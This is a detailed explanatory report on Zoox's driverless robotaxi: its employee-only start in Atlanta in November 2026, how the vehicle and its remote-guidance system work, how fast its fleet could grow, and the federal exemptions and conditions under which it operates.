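# Zoox's Robotaxis in Atlanta Ahead of Public Rides

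## What began in Atlanta in November 2026

Zoox, an American company owned by Amazon since 2020, designs, builds and operates robotaxis, which are self-driving vehicles that carry passengers on request with no human driver aboard. On 13 November 2026, Zoox announced that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat, was driving on public streets in Atlanta, Georgia. The public cannot ride in it yet. According to CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* (2026), the first rides are for Zoox employees and their family and friends, and the company plans to open its Explorers early rider programme in Atlanta in 2027.

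Three days later, on 16 November, Uber began offering Zoox rides through its app in Las Vegas, a launch that is easy to confuse with the one in Atlanta. Los Angeles is due to follow in 2027, as Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026) reported. Zoox and Uber (2026) named those two cities when they announced their partnership in March, and they do not appear to have announced anything for Atlanta. Someone in Atlanta who gets a driverless car through Uber today is probably riding with Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

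### Zoox and its two kinds of vehicle

Jesse Levinson and Tim Kentley-Klay founded Zoox in 2014. The company built its first self-driving prototype in 2015, and in 2016 California allowed it to test with safety drivers, who sit at the wheel ready to take over. These dates come from Zoox's press kit (2026). Amazon bought the company in 2020, though press reports differ on the price. When Amazon announced the purchase, it said Zoox would remain a standalone business, with Aicha Evans as chief executive and Levinson as chief technology officer. Both still held those jobs in March 2026, when Zoox had more than 3,000 employees.

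Zoox unveiled its purpose-built robotaxi in the year of the sale. The company designed the vehicle from scratch, with no place or controls for a driver, rather than converting an existing car. It carries up to four people, who sit facing each other. It first drove on public roads in 2023, in Las Vegas and in Foster City, California, where Zoox is based.

Zoox manufactures its own vehicle, runs its own depots and controls nearly everything a customer deals with, while Waymo and Uber increasingly rely on partners to build vehicles and look after fleets. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) called Zoox's approach the harder path because the company has more to get right, though its profits could eventually be larger.

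In a robotaxi, an automated driving system made up of sensors, computers and software does all the driving. Zoox also mounts its sensors on ordinary cars, called test vehicles, which it uses to map streets and test the software. These cars keep their steering wheels and pedals, and a safety driver sits behind the wheel.

Zoox has had test vehicles in Atlanta since spring 2025. At that time it gave the public no rides in either its test vehicles or its purpose-built robotaxis, and it charged no fares in any city (Insurance Journal, 2025). In November 2026, Zoox began operating the robotaxi in Atlanta, with nobody aboard who can take over. A safety driver in a test vehicle can brake when the automated driving system makes a mistake, but the robotaxi has no brake pedal, so human help has to come remotely. Focal News' *Driverless Zoox Pods Start Carrying Passengers in Midtown Atlanta* (2026),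 citing the company's 2024 safety report, describes teams who monitor the vehicles remotely and can assist in difficult situations.

A robotaxi drives only within its operating area, the set of streets and conditions in which it is allowed and able to drive. That area is limited by a geofence, a boundary on the map that the vehicle does not cross, and by things like speed, weather and darkness. At an early stage in Las Vegas, when only employees rode, Zoox's vehicles stayed inside a geofence with a five-mile radius around its local headquarters and drove at up to 45 miles per hour, at night and in light rain, according to The Robot Report. By that description, a street inside the geofence could still be outside the operating area during a thunderstorm.

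### The first weeks

The robotaxis started near Atlantic Station, Woodward and Home Park, an area that Zoox describes as northwest Atlanta and Focal News places in Midtown. Atlantic Station is a district of shops, offices and flats on the site of an old steel mill, and Home Park is a residential neighbourhood beside the Georgia Tech campus.

People in Atlanta had seen self-driving vehicles before. Waymo's cars were already common, and in May 2025 The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) described self-driving Toyota minivans that May Mobility was testing in the city with Lyft. Shenelle Wilson, who lives in Home Park, told Focal News that she first mistook the Zoox vehicle for a Waymo. She compared its look to a ski lift and said she would want to face forward because of motion sickness.

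The exact day the employee rides began is unclear. On the day of the announcement, CBS News wrote that the first rides "will be limited" to employees and their guests. Three days later WSB-TV's *New robotaxi rolls out in Atlanta but not all riders are* (2026) said rides were available "right now" to the same group, and Focal News reported that Zoox had started carrying a limited number of riders. The simplest reading that fits all three reports is that rides began on 13 November or within a few days of it. All three rely on what the company said, so they are weaker evidence than three independent reports would be. The residents Focal News interviewed discussed whether they would ride in a robotaxi and did not describe having done so.

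WSB-TV also reported that Zoox will expand its routes and its group of riders over the coming year. Focal News expects a waitlist to open "in the coming months", before Explorers starts. Focal News is a small local site, but this order matches what Zoox has said about Los Angeles. The company began driving its robotaxi there, in Santa Monica, later in November, again only for employees, family and friends. Hall (2026), in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, reported that Zoox plans to open a waitlist next year and start Explorers after that.

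### Is the service open?

Headlines are a poor guide here. Herger (2026), in *Zoox Begins Tests in Atlanta*, and Focal News described the same event, the one as the start of testing and the other as the start of carrying passengers. Hall's headline has the robotaxi "launching" in Santa Monica, where no member of the public can get into one. It is more useful to ask five separate things about a robotaxi service:

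- Does it run with no driver aboard?
- May outsiders ride, meaning people with no connection to the company?
- May anyone ride, without an invitation or a place on a list?
- Do passengers pay fares?
- Does it cover useful parts of the city at useful hours?

Zoox in Atlanta passes on the driver and, so far, on nothing else.

Zoox's vehicle has no driver's seat, so an onlooker can tell that it has no safety driver. With other companies an onlooker has to check, because a converted car can have the full set of sensors on its roof and still carry a safety driver. In that case, the company is not yet relying on the automated driving system alone. Even when a vehicle has no driver, residents may not be able to ride in it yet. Zoox had vehicles without a driver's seat on the streets of Las Vegas for about two years before it let the public ride in them.

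Family and friends may well give honest opinions, but they are not outsiders, because they got their seats through someone at Zoox. The Explorers programme opens rides to people without that connection. In San Francisco, Zoox began inviting members of the public off its waitlist in November 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox offers its first public autonomous rides in San Francisco* (2025). If the Atlanta plan holds, the city will reach the same point some time in 2027.

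Zoox's progress in Austin and Miami gives some reason to treat that date as a target. Both cities are a stage ahead of Atlanta, and Zoox began there in the same way, with a small area and rides for employees and their guests. CBT News' *Amazon’s Zoox to launch robotaxi service in Austin, Miami* reported that the company was preparing to admit selected members of the public in both cities before the end of 2026, but Herger still listed both as test cities in mid-November.

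A service that admits some outside riders may still be far from open to everyone. A year after Explorers opened in San Francisco, Hall still described the service there as an early rider programme. CBT News put Zoox's waitlist at about 500,000 people, more than the 350,000 riders the company had carried by then, so a place on the list may not mean a ride soon. Waymo opened much faster in Atlanta, admitting a limited selection of riders in May 2025 and becoming available to Uber's customers in the city about five weeks later, on 24 June. Even then, riders could not specifically request a Waymo. The Uber app matches riders with cars, and a setting in the app improves the odds of getting a driverless one.

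Fares came late in Las Vegas too. Zoox opened there to the public in September 2025 with free rides (Mathews, 2025, *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas*) and started charging in August 2026. Much of the delay was legal, because US safety standards assume controls for a human driver and Zoox needed a federal exemption before it could run the vehicle as a business. Many people will try a strange new vehicle once if it is free. Outside observers can see whether riders prefer it to an ordinary taxi at the same price, and whether the income comes close to the cost of the ride, only once riders pay. Atlanta seems some way from charging fares, since Focal News reports that the early riders there will travel free in return for feedback.

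Coverage is the hardest of the five to judge, because a service can look large on a map and still be of little use. The early Las Vegas geofence had a five-mile radius and covered nearly 80 square miles, but outsiders could not ride in it. When the public service opened in 2025, passengers could get in and out only at a few approved places, which suited visitors travelling between attractions but did little for residents who wanted to get home. By November 2026 the Las Vegas service covered the Strip, the city centre and the Arts District, among other areas, according to Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026).

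Waymo is the obvious comparison for Zoox in Atlanta. Its service there began with 65 square miles, Transport Topics reported, and had about 100 vehicles by February 2026, according to James (2026) in *Reinvented Wheel*. One of the regular riders James met, Lee Rogers, is legally blind, does not drive, and has always used ride-hailing to get around. For someone in her position, a robotaxi can replace a booked car only if it runs when and where she needs to travel. Zoox has so far named three neighbourhoods. A trip from Home Park to the shops at Atlantic Station might fit inside them, but a trip to the airport, some ten miles to the south, would not.

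## Designing and building a car without driver's controls

The Zoox robotaxi is 3.63 metres (just under 12 feet) long, about the same as a Fiat 500, but weighs about twice as much, at 2,650 kilograms. It is 1.95 metres tall. These measurements come from Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), a guide for police and firefighters dealing with a vehicle that has no driver on board.

### The vehicle, part by part

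Each seat in the two facing rows has its own touchscreen. The vehicle has identical ends and drives equally well in either direction, so it can leave a parking space or dead end without turning round. Zoox warns passengers in its *Rider Manual* (2025) that the direction can change during a trip. Shenelle Wilson, the Home Park resident who worried about motion sickness, could therefore pick a forward-facing seat and still travel part of the way backwards.

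The car has doors on both sides, but at a roadside stop only the kerbside doors open. Passengers normally open them from the touchscreen. If that fails and they cannot reach Zoox's staff, they can pull one of two emergency handles at diagonally opposite corners of the cabin.

Carmakers usually put the front airbags in the steering wheel and dashboard, which this vehicle doesn't have. Its frontal airbags drop from the ceiling, one in front of each seat. A larger U-shaped airbag comes down from the ceiling to protect people in a side crash and to give the frontal airbags something to press against. Other airbags keep debris out of the cabin or protect the pelvis. An airbag inside each seat cushion lifts the front edge of the seat so that the passenger does not slide forward. It inflates only in seats that face the direction of travel, and only in a fast frontal crash. A control unit works out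 how severe the crash is, where it came from and which seats have people in them, and triggers the airbags to match.

When the crash avoidance system switches on, a motor in each seat belt pulls in the slack, then releases it if no crash follows. The ride does not start until everyone has buckled up.

In an ordinary car, the driver is the last backup. If the electronics fail, pressing the pedal still pushes fluid to the brakes, and turning the steering wheel still turns the front wheels. A computer controls the Zoox vehicle's brakes and four-wheel steering, so each needs a backup. EVMagz, a small trade site, describes duplicate steering, braking and power systems. It calls the design "fail-operational", meaning that after a single failure the vehicle should still pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open its doors, whereas a more traditional design might shut down.

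Each end of the vehicle has its own electric motor and its own 400-volt battery, which sits beneath the seats. The two batteries normally work together, and if one develops a minor fault, the other can run everything. A dangerous fault in either battery, however, makes the vehicle shut down the whole high-voltage system, which leaves the motors without power. Separate 12-volt batteries keep the lights, communications and powered doors working for up to five minutes after a crash.

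When Zoox unveiled the vehicle in 2020, it gave the total battery capacity as 133 kilowatt-hours, enough for 16 hours between charges, according to Axios' *Zoox unveils a modern stagecoach for the driverless era*. Longer running times matter commercially because a robotaxi can't carry paying passengers while it charges.

The vehicle's top speed is 75 mph in either direction, Quartz (2026) reported, citing TechCrunch. But in 2025 Zoox limited driverless trips to roads with a posted limit of up to 45 mph in Las Vegas, 40 mph in Foster City and 25 mph in San Francisco. It also ruled out heavy rain, snow, winds above 25 mph, and roads hidden under large puddles or a lot of leaves. Atlanta's limits may be different, but a trip to the airport by interstate would require a higher speed limit than any of these and a larger map.

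### What changed in 2026

On 24 June 2026, Zoox showed the version it intends to mass-produce. The basic layout and top speed stayed the same, and most changes concern comfort. The seats and headrests have more padding, the cupholders are wider and the touchscreens stand out more. The upholstery is now pale green and the floor grey, partly to help passengers notice a phone they have left behind, according to a second Quartz (2026) article. Zoox said it had drawn on feedback from half a million riders (Awan, 2026, *Zoox unveils next-gen robotaxi*).

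The exterior changes are more useful to other people on the road. Since both ends look alike, a driver behind a stationary Zoox may not know which way it is about to go. The company moved the reflectors to where they are easier to see and made them change colour to show which end is currently the front, according to Engadget's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car*. Engadget also lists two-way audio on the doors as new, although Zoox's guide for emergency services already described such a system in 2025.

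### From sensors to a path

To pass a double-parked car on a narrow residential street, a Zoox robotaxi would have to cross into the oncoming lane. Its automated driving system has to identify what is around it, predict what everyone will do next, and choose a path. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* explained these stages in 2024 or earlier, and Zoox has probably changed parts of the software since.

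The sensors sit high on the four corners of the vehicle. Their views overlap, cover the full circle and can reach more than 100 metres. Zoox uses several kinds because each is good at something different:

- Ordinary cameras record colour and light, such as the flashing hazards, a lane marking or a traffic signal.
- Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives precise distances. It can measure whether the gap beside the parked car is wide enough.
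- Radar uses radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed directly and copes better with rain, so it is well suited to tracking a car coming the other way.
- Thermal cameras record heat. A person standing between parked cars at night is hard to see in an ordinary picture and much easier to see in a thermal one.
- Microphones can pick up a siren before the ambulance comes into view.

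The vehicle carries a detailed map, called the Zoox Road Network, of speed limits, road rules, junction layouts and traffic light positions. The map might show, for example, that a street is two-way with a 25 mph limit. It cannot show a car that has double-parked since Zoox mapped the street, so the system has to combine the map with live data.

It does this by drawing the scene from above, with the robotaxi in the middle. A colour photograph has three layers, for red, green and blue, while this picture has about 60. One layer might mark which pedestrians are holding a phone, because they tend to move differently. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, uses the picture to predict a range of possible paths for every moving thing nearby, with a probability for each. The double-parked car will most likely stay parked, but it may pull out, and someone on the pavement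 may step into the road.

Zoox trains this network on recordings from its test vehicles. The recordings show where each person and car went next, so nobody has to label the right answers by hand. The predictions extend about eight seconds ahead, and the software recalculates them every tenth of a second. At 25 mph, a car travels about 90 metres in eight seconds and just over one metre between updates.

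The last stage, the planner, uses the predictions to choose what the robotaxi does. In an invented but plausible example, the robotaxi needs to drive 20 metres in the oncoming lane to get round the parked car on the narrow street. At 10 mph, this takes about four and a half seconds. Another car, 80 metres away and approaching at 25 mph, will cover 50 metres in that time, so the two will be only 10 metres apart when the robotaxi gets back into its own lane. That is less than a second's driving, so the robotaxi should wait, let the other car through and look again.

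But a driver who always waits like this may never get down a busy street. People edge out, and others slow down to let them in. A planner that treated the approaching car's speed as fixed would miss that possibility. Zoox was therefore working on a version in which the planner could use the prediction software to test its own moves, for example by checking how another driver would be likely to respond if the robotaxi moved out a little. The company was also adding a second type of network that represents how road users affect one another.

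### When the system is unsure

A stationary car without its hazard lights on may be double-parked, or it may be the last in a queue for a traffic light around the bend. Overtaking makes sense if the car is double-parked, but could leave the robotaxi stranded in the wrong lane if the car is in a queue. If the system cannot tell which it is, it can ask for remote guidance, which Zoox calls TeleGuidance.

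The request goes to an employee whom Zoox calls a tactician, at one of several centres in the United States. The tactician can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, and can also see the system's planned actions. The tactician might confirm that the car is parked or suggest a path round it. NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quotes a 2024 New York Times description of the same process at a construction site, where an alert appears on a technician's screen and the technician uses a mouse to draw a new route for the vehicle.

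A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance, and so depends on a fast, unbroken video link. Senator Edward Markey's office, which questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026, cited research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made people drive worse. At 25 mph a vehicle travels more than three metres in that time. Zoox told Markey in its reply of 3 March 2026 that its tacticians cannot drive the vehicle. They send advice, which the automated driving system can follow or reject, and the system does all the steering and braking. A delay therefore mostly means lost time. Waymo, which works in a similar way, put its typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for staff in America and 250 for those abroad, and said that a complete answer takes seconds.

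Still, someone who draws the route has considerable influence over where the vehicle goes. Phil Koopman, who researches the safety of self-driving vehicles, rejects the industry's claim that such staff play no part in safety. He argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the claim lets companies avoid responsibility for removing safety drivers too early. Zoox's defence is that the vehicle will not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a risk. This safeguard should work well when a suggested path runs into a cyclist, because the sensors can detect the cyclist. It is weaker when a tactician misreads a situation, such as by mistaking a queue of traffic for a parked car. The vehicle requests help in such a case because it cannot tell the two apart, so it is poorly placed to catch the mistake.

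Outsiders cannot tell how often Zoox's vehicles call for remote help. Markey asked the companies for this figure, but Zoox did not give one in its reply. Zoox did say that it records everything tacticians enter and does not ask the government to keep its written accounts of crashes confidential. The public record should therefore mention remote guidance if it played a part in a crash serious enough to report, but it does not include requests that led to a delay at worst.

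Zoox says the vehicle can also manage without a connection and pull over by itself. When tacticians are too busy, the company can bring in more of them, move requests to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Passengers can press a button to request a stop, but the vehicle waits until it is safe. If it stops unexpectedly, they should stay seated with their belts on until it moves again or someone from Zoox contacts them.

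If remote guidance does not get the vehicle moving, Zoox sends staff to the scene. Police officers cannot switch off the automated driving system and have to ask a remote operator or the Zoox staff at the scene to do it. A vehicle that cannot move under its own power needs a tow truck, preferably a flatbed, because towing it with its wheels on the ground would cause serious damage and could overheat the high-voltage system. The crew also has to put small wheeled platforms under all four tyres because Zoox's staff at the scene cannot release the parking brake. All this may take a while, and the vehicle blocks the street in the meantime.

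### A new vehicle or a converted car

A stranded Waymo is easier to move than a stranded Zoox, because an employee can get in and drive it away. Fortune (2024) called the missing steering wheel a big gamble for that reason. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, told the magazine's conference that towing was "the worst case scenario". The difference matters more if vehicles get stuck often. A company with a hundred vehicles can send a crew to each stranded one, but ten thousand vehicles with the same failure rate would need a hundred times as many visits.

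Conversion also makes testing easier. Waymo drove millions of miles with a person at the wheel before removing the driver. Zoox can do this in its test vehicles, which carry nearly the same sensors as the robotaxi, but they are Toyota Highlanders with a different shape, weight and steering. The company had to rely more on simulation and analysis for the robotaxi, its safety chief Qi Hommes said in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). The design also required Zoox to seek a federal exemption. General Motors had planned a similar vehicle, the Origin, but shelved it. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the company preferred to get rid of the risk.

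The largest advantage of conversion so far has been speed. Waymo buys cars from Jaguar, Geely and Hyundai and adds its own equipment, so it can use existing factories. It had more than 2,000 vehicles in December 2025, when Zoox had about 50 (Rogelberg, 2025, *Amazon's ride-hailing exec wants to 'move people around' in robotaxis*). Waymo says its manufacturing partners can turn out "tens of thousands of units a year" (*Waymo's next-gen robotaxi is ready for passengers*).

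Levinson, Zoox's chief technology officer, argues that a car designed for a human driver reflects a century of design choices that a robotaxi does not need. Removing the driver's seat and controls leaves room for four adults to face each other in a vehicle shorter than most family cars, and Levinson thinks friends will prefer this seating. *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026* (Gerut, 2025) reports that Levinson also counts the larger battery as an advantage, because the vehicle spends less time charging. Scale AI's *How Zoox builds autonomous vehicles from the wheels up* explains that the company can place sensors where they have the clearest view, and that four-wheel steering helps in tight spaces.

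Building its own car also gives Zoox more control. Zoox (2026) argues that designing the vehicle, the software and the fleet operation together lets it improve safety across all of them. As it told regulators in its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), it also owns every vehicle it builds, so when it finds a fault it can take the whole fleet off the road without tracing owners. Waymo can do much of this with its own fleet, but it has less control over the base vehicle.

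Cabin design is becoming a weaker reason for building a robotaxi from scratch. The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* describes Waymo's newest car, the Ojai, as having a higher ceiling, a lower step and a removable steering wheel. The Ojai also has 23 cameras, lidars and radars, 42 per cent fewer than Waymo's previous model, while Zoox's vehicle has about 40 sensors. Sensor count is only a rough guide to cost, and Zoox does not appear to have published what one of its vehicles costs to build. But Zoox makes its own vehicle in small numbers and uses more sensors, so its vehicle is unlikely to be cheaper than Waymo's at present. Zoox's approach could succeed if passengers clearly prefer its vehicle and it can build enough of them. On the evidence so far, Waymo's approach has been the better way to get a large fleet onto the road.

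### How fast the fleet can grow

Zoox had built a little more than 100 robotaxis by August 2026, according to Axios. Waymo had about that many in Atlanta alone in February. Zoox has since deployed robotaxis in Atlanta and Santa Monica, and may have built more for those launches or used vehicles it already had.

Zoox opened a factory for the robotaxi in Hayward, California, in 2025. The 220,000-square-foot building should be able to produce up to 100 vehicles a week, according to The Next Web's *Zoox redesigns its robotaxi interior ahead of commercial launch* (2026). Zoox hopes to eventually build 10,000 a year, nearly twice that rate. In August, Oitzman described the company as still working up to 100 a week (*Zoox unveils production-ready robotaxi for U.S. expansion*, 2026).

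Zoox's federal exemption also limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Carscoops. At 100 vehicles a week, the factory would reach the annual limit in 25 weeks.

The table shows how long it would take to expand a fleet of 100 vehicles at different rates if none wear out. The first row's rate is based on assumed growth from about 50 vehicles in December 2025 to about 100 in August 2026. This rate is rough because the December figure counts a test fleet in two cities, while the August figure counts every vehicle built.

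| Rate of production | To reach 1,000 | To reach 2,000 | To reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 in eight months (apparent recent pace) | 12 years | 25 years | More than a century |
| 2,500 a year (legal limit) | 19 weeks | 40 weeks | Not possible within the two-year exemption |
| 100 a week (planned factory rate) | 9 weeks | 19 weeks | Just under 2 years |
| 10,000 a year (long-term hope) | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 year |

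The pace in the first row dates from before Zoox had a final design or permission to charge fares, and nobody expects it to continue. The gap between that row and the others shows how much depends on an unproven factory. At even half the factory's planned rate, Zoox could have 1,000 vehicles in about four months. Outsiders can check production fairly easily by watching the size of the fleet. If Zoox still has only a few hundred vehicles in late 2027, production has fallen far short of the plan.

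Levinson told Axios that Zoox would spend "double-digit billions" of dollars to scale the technology. He did not say over how many years, and the money presumably has to cover software and depots as well as vehicles. At $10 billion, the bottom of that range, the spending would come to $1 million per robotaxi for a fleet of 10,000, or $100,000 each for a fleet of 100,000. Zoox would need a decade to build the larger fleet at 10,000 vehicles a year.

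## Getting permission to run it on public roads

Until the summer of 2026, federal rules barred Zoox from charging for rides in the vehicles it built, so a bigger factory would have done little for its income. State and local governments also have a say in whether a robotaxi can run in an American city. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes the traditional split, in which Washington sets safety standards for vehicles, states license drivers, and local governments regulate the use of roads. Robotaxis fit this split badly because the vehicle is also the driver. States have filled much of the gap with laws on when a car may drive itself and when a company may carry passengers in it. Cities keep whatever powers their state has not taken away.

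Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* explains that Waymo's current cars do not need the kind of federal approval Zoox had to get, because they still have steering wheels and pedals. Zoox took four years to get that approval.

### Zoox certifies its own vehicle

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are the US rules on how a new vehicle must be built, including its brakes, lamps and airbags. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the standards, and no official inspects a new model before it goes on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes and enforces the standards, can investigate afterwards.

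According to Korosec (2025), in *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*, Zoox announced in July 2022 that it had certified its robotaxi in this way, even though the car has no brake pedal. Zoox said its safety staff had used physical tests, computer simulations and engineering analyses to show that the vehicle met every standard and exceeded some. NHTSA quoted this statement in a Special Order, a formal demand for information, and told Zoox to explain the basis for its claim. Korosec dates the start of the investigation to March 2023, though some outlets put it in 2022.

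NHTSA and Zoox disagreed mainly about how to read the standards. NHTSA said the vehicle needed certain hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors, even if no human would ever drive it. Zoox said in a June 2025 letter that it had certified the vehicle in good faith, based on a reasonable reading of the rules. It pointed out that NHTSA had already accepted that an automated vehicle can do without a driver's seat and at least some manual controls, and said it was unclear why other controls were still required. Zoox thought NHTSA could settle the question by issuing an interpretation of its rules, but NHTSA held that Zoox needed an exemption.

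In the same letter, Zoox applied for an exemption without conceding the argument. It said it would keep its vehicles on the road while NHTSA considered the request, and that it expected the investigation to end once it had permission. In August 2025, NHTSA granted the exemption and closed the investigation, on condition that Zoox remove or cover every statement that its vehicles met the federal standards. By then, the robotaxi had been driving on public roads since 2023 under a certification that NHTSA did not accept.

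### The letter of August 2025

Zoox had received a demonstration exemption, which lets a company run listed non-compliant vehicles for research or demonstrations, but not as a business. For years, only imported vehicles were eligible, and NHTSA approved 347 automated vehicles for projects in 31 states between 2016 and 2024. It opened the programme to vehicles built in America in April 2025, and Zoox was the first company to benefit. Zoox applied on 5 June and received the exemption on 4 August.

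NHTSA answered with a letter that set 28 conditions (NHTSA, 2025). The letter covered only the vehicles on an attached list, and only on specified roads in Foster City, San Francisco and Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. It also contains the speed and weather limits that applied to Zoox's driverless trips in 2025. It does not mention Atlanta, though Zoox had told NHTSA that it would eventually want to add Austin and Miami. Zoox needed further permission to add those cities or to change the routes, the driving conditions or the vehicles' capabilities, and NHTSA asked for at least 45 days to respond.

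Zoox also could not charge fares. The company had argued that the law itself does not forbid commercial activity under a demonstration exemption, and had offered not to take fares through its own app. NHTSA went further and banned any transport service in exchange for revenue-generating fares. This is one reason Zoox's first public rides in Las Vegas were free.

NHTSA also required a trained remote assistant to be on duty whenever the vehicles were running, paying attention and ready to make any of them stop or pull over. A field crew had to be available to go to any vehicle and move it to safety. The letter allows remote driving, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation", only for this purpose. A crew can therefore move a stranded robotaxi a short way under its own power, and needs a tow truck only if the motors or steering don't work. If the crew does the driving, this is consistent with Zoox's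 statement to Senator Markey that its tacticians cannot drive the vehicles.

The letter also limited Zoox to 50 vehicles on the road at once until the company had filed reports on its first full month, supplied some extra figures for August and met NHTSA to discuss them. Zoox still had only about 50 vehicles that December, so the limit probably made little difference.

The reporting rules were more demanding. Zoox had one business day to tell NHTSA about a crash or an injury. It had five to report less serious events, such as a traffic ticket, an unexpected lane departure, or a vehicle that sat in a traffic lane for more than two minutes because it could not continue without help. Every month it also had to list:

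- each unplanned occasion on which a remote assistant gave a vehicle confirmation, help or guidance
- each time a vehicle lost its connection to the operations centre for more than 15 seconds
- each time the automated driving system switched off unexpectedly or a system failed
- each case of braking or accelerating harder than 0.5 g, a force that would stop a car from 25 mph in a little over two seconds.

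Each entry had to include the time, place, weather and vehicle's speed, and Zoox had to keep video of the event for at least four months. Zoox also had to report how many miles each vehicle had driven, so NHTSA should know how often the vehicles need remote help per mile. Zoox left a similar figure out of its reply to Markey. The public doesn't know the rate because Zoox sends these reports to the agency, and the letter doesn't require anyone to publish them.

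Zoox had to tell members of the public before they boarded that the robotaxi was a demonstration vehicle exempt from some safety standards. NHTSA defined "members of the public" as anyone who does not work for Zoox. Children under eight could not ride, and older children needed an adult with them.

The permission expired on 4 August 2026. Without a new one by then, Zoox would have had 15 days to prove that it had exported the vehicles, destroyed them or taken them off public roads. The new permission took effect four days before the old one expired.

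### Permission to run a business

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after it received the demonstration letter. Under 49 CFR Part 555, NHTSA can let a manufacturer deploy a limited number of non-compliant vehicles commercially. The agency announced the application in September 2025, invited comments on it in March 2026, and granted the exemption on 30 July 2026. The law firm Baker Donelson says in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* that no company had previously received such an exemption for a passenger-carrying automated vehicle without manual controls.

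The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years. Zoox cannot sell any of them to the public.

Commercial exemptions had previously applied only to vehicles built after the exemption took effect, which would have excluded the hundred or so robotaxis Zoox already had. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, which announced Zoox's exemption, also announced a rule that lets the head of the agency include vehicles built earlier. Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, presumably in vehicles from that older fleet.

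The exemption waives parts of eight standards, which NHTSA (2026) lists in its formal notice. The table shows where each standard assumes a human driver. The agency has already proposed changing some of these standards to suit automated vehicles and has said it intends to change others.

| Standard | Subject | What assumes a driver | Change for automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | Windscreen defrosting and defogging | Someone has to see the road through the glass | Proposed |
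| 104 | Windscreen wiping and washing | Someone has to see the road through the glass | Proposed |
| 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Some switches and indicator lights are for a driver | Intended |
| 111 | Rear visibility | Mirrors and a camera display | Intended |
| 135 | Brakes | A foot pedal | Proposed |
| 201 | Protection when people hit the interior | Sun visors | Intended |
| 205 | Window glass | Someone has to see the road through the glass | Not on NHTSA's list |
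| 208 | Protection of occupants in a crash | Warning labels | Intended |

The exemption in the last row probably doesn't excuse Zoox from protecting its passengers in a crash, because it covers only portions of the standard. NHTSA mentions sun visors and warning labels when it describes its own plans for standards 201 and 208, and Zoox's application included an airbag label as an appendix. The waiver most likely concerns items of that kind rather than the airbags themselves.

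NHTSA says companies may no longer need individual exemptions if it completes all its planned changes. The timing matters to Zoox because its exemption ends in 2028 and limits how many vehicles it can add before then.

### What "equally safe" means

The law allows a commercial exemption on any of four grounds. One, which the vehicle suppliers' association MEMA (2026) cited in its comments, is that the exemption would make it easier to develop or test a new safety feature. Zoox applied on a different ground, arguing that the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met them all. To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to agree with that argument and also find that the exemption served the public interest and the aims of the federal vehicle safety law.

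Because the test is of overall safety, a vehicle can fail a particular requirement and still pass if it achieves the same safety in another way. Wipers, for example, let a driver see in the rain. Nobody looks through the windscreen to drive a Zoox, so a sensible comparison is between a driver's view through a wiped windscreen and what the robotaxi's sensors can detect in the same rain. For brakes, the comparison is between a car that stops when someone presses a pedal and one that stops when a computer applies the brakes.

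NHTSA concluded that the Zoox vehicle was as safe as an equivalent vehicle that met the waived standards. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, said in an interview that the vehicle's systems exceed what the standards require, but added that "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately" (Carrier Management, 2026).

Federal standards test a car's brakes, but none yet tests how well its software drives. A car with excellent brakes can still hit someone if the software applies them too late. The finding of equal safety is therefore most convincing for the hardware, and NHTSA is relying on conditions and monitoring to address how the software drives.

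The agency is paying for a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first national standards on automated driving. If the project takes the full three years, it will finish after Zoox's exemption ends.

### Objections to the exemption

NHTSA received 120 comments on the application. Business groups generally supported it. MEMA wanted regulation that does not favour one technology over another. In *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, signed by Crenshaw, the US Chamber of Commerce stressed America's lead in a growing industry. The Transportation Trades Department, which represents transport unions within the AFL-CIO, opposed the application in *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026).

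Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, made the most specific complaint. He told the Associated Press he had seen a lot of promises and glossy language but "no data behind the promises" (carried by PBS as *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*).

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Kurdock is right. Zoox asked NHTSA to keep parts of its application confidential, so the public file contains only redacted versions of the application, its appendices and the company's answers to the agency's questions, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*. NHTSA may well have seen the data he found missing, but if so, the public has to take part of the finding on trust because independent engineers can't check it.

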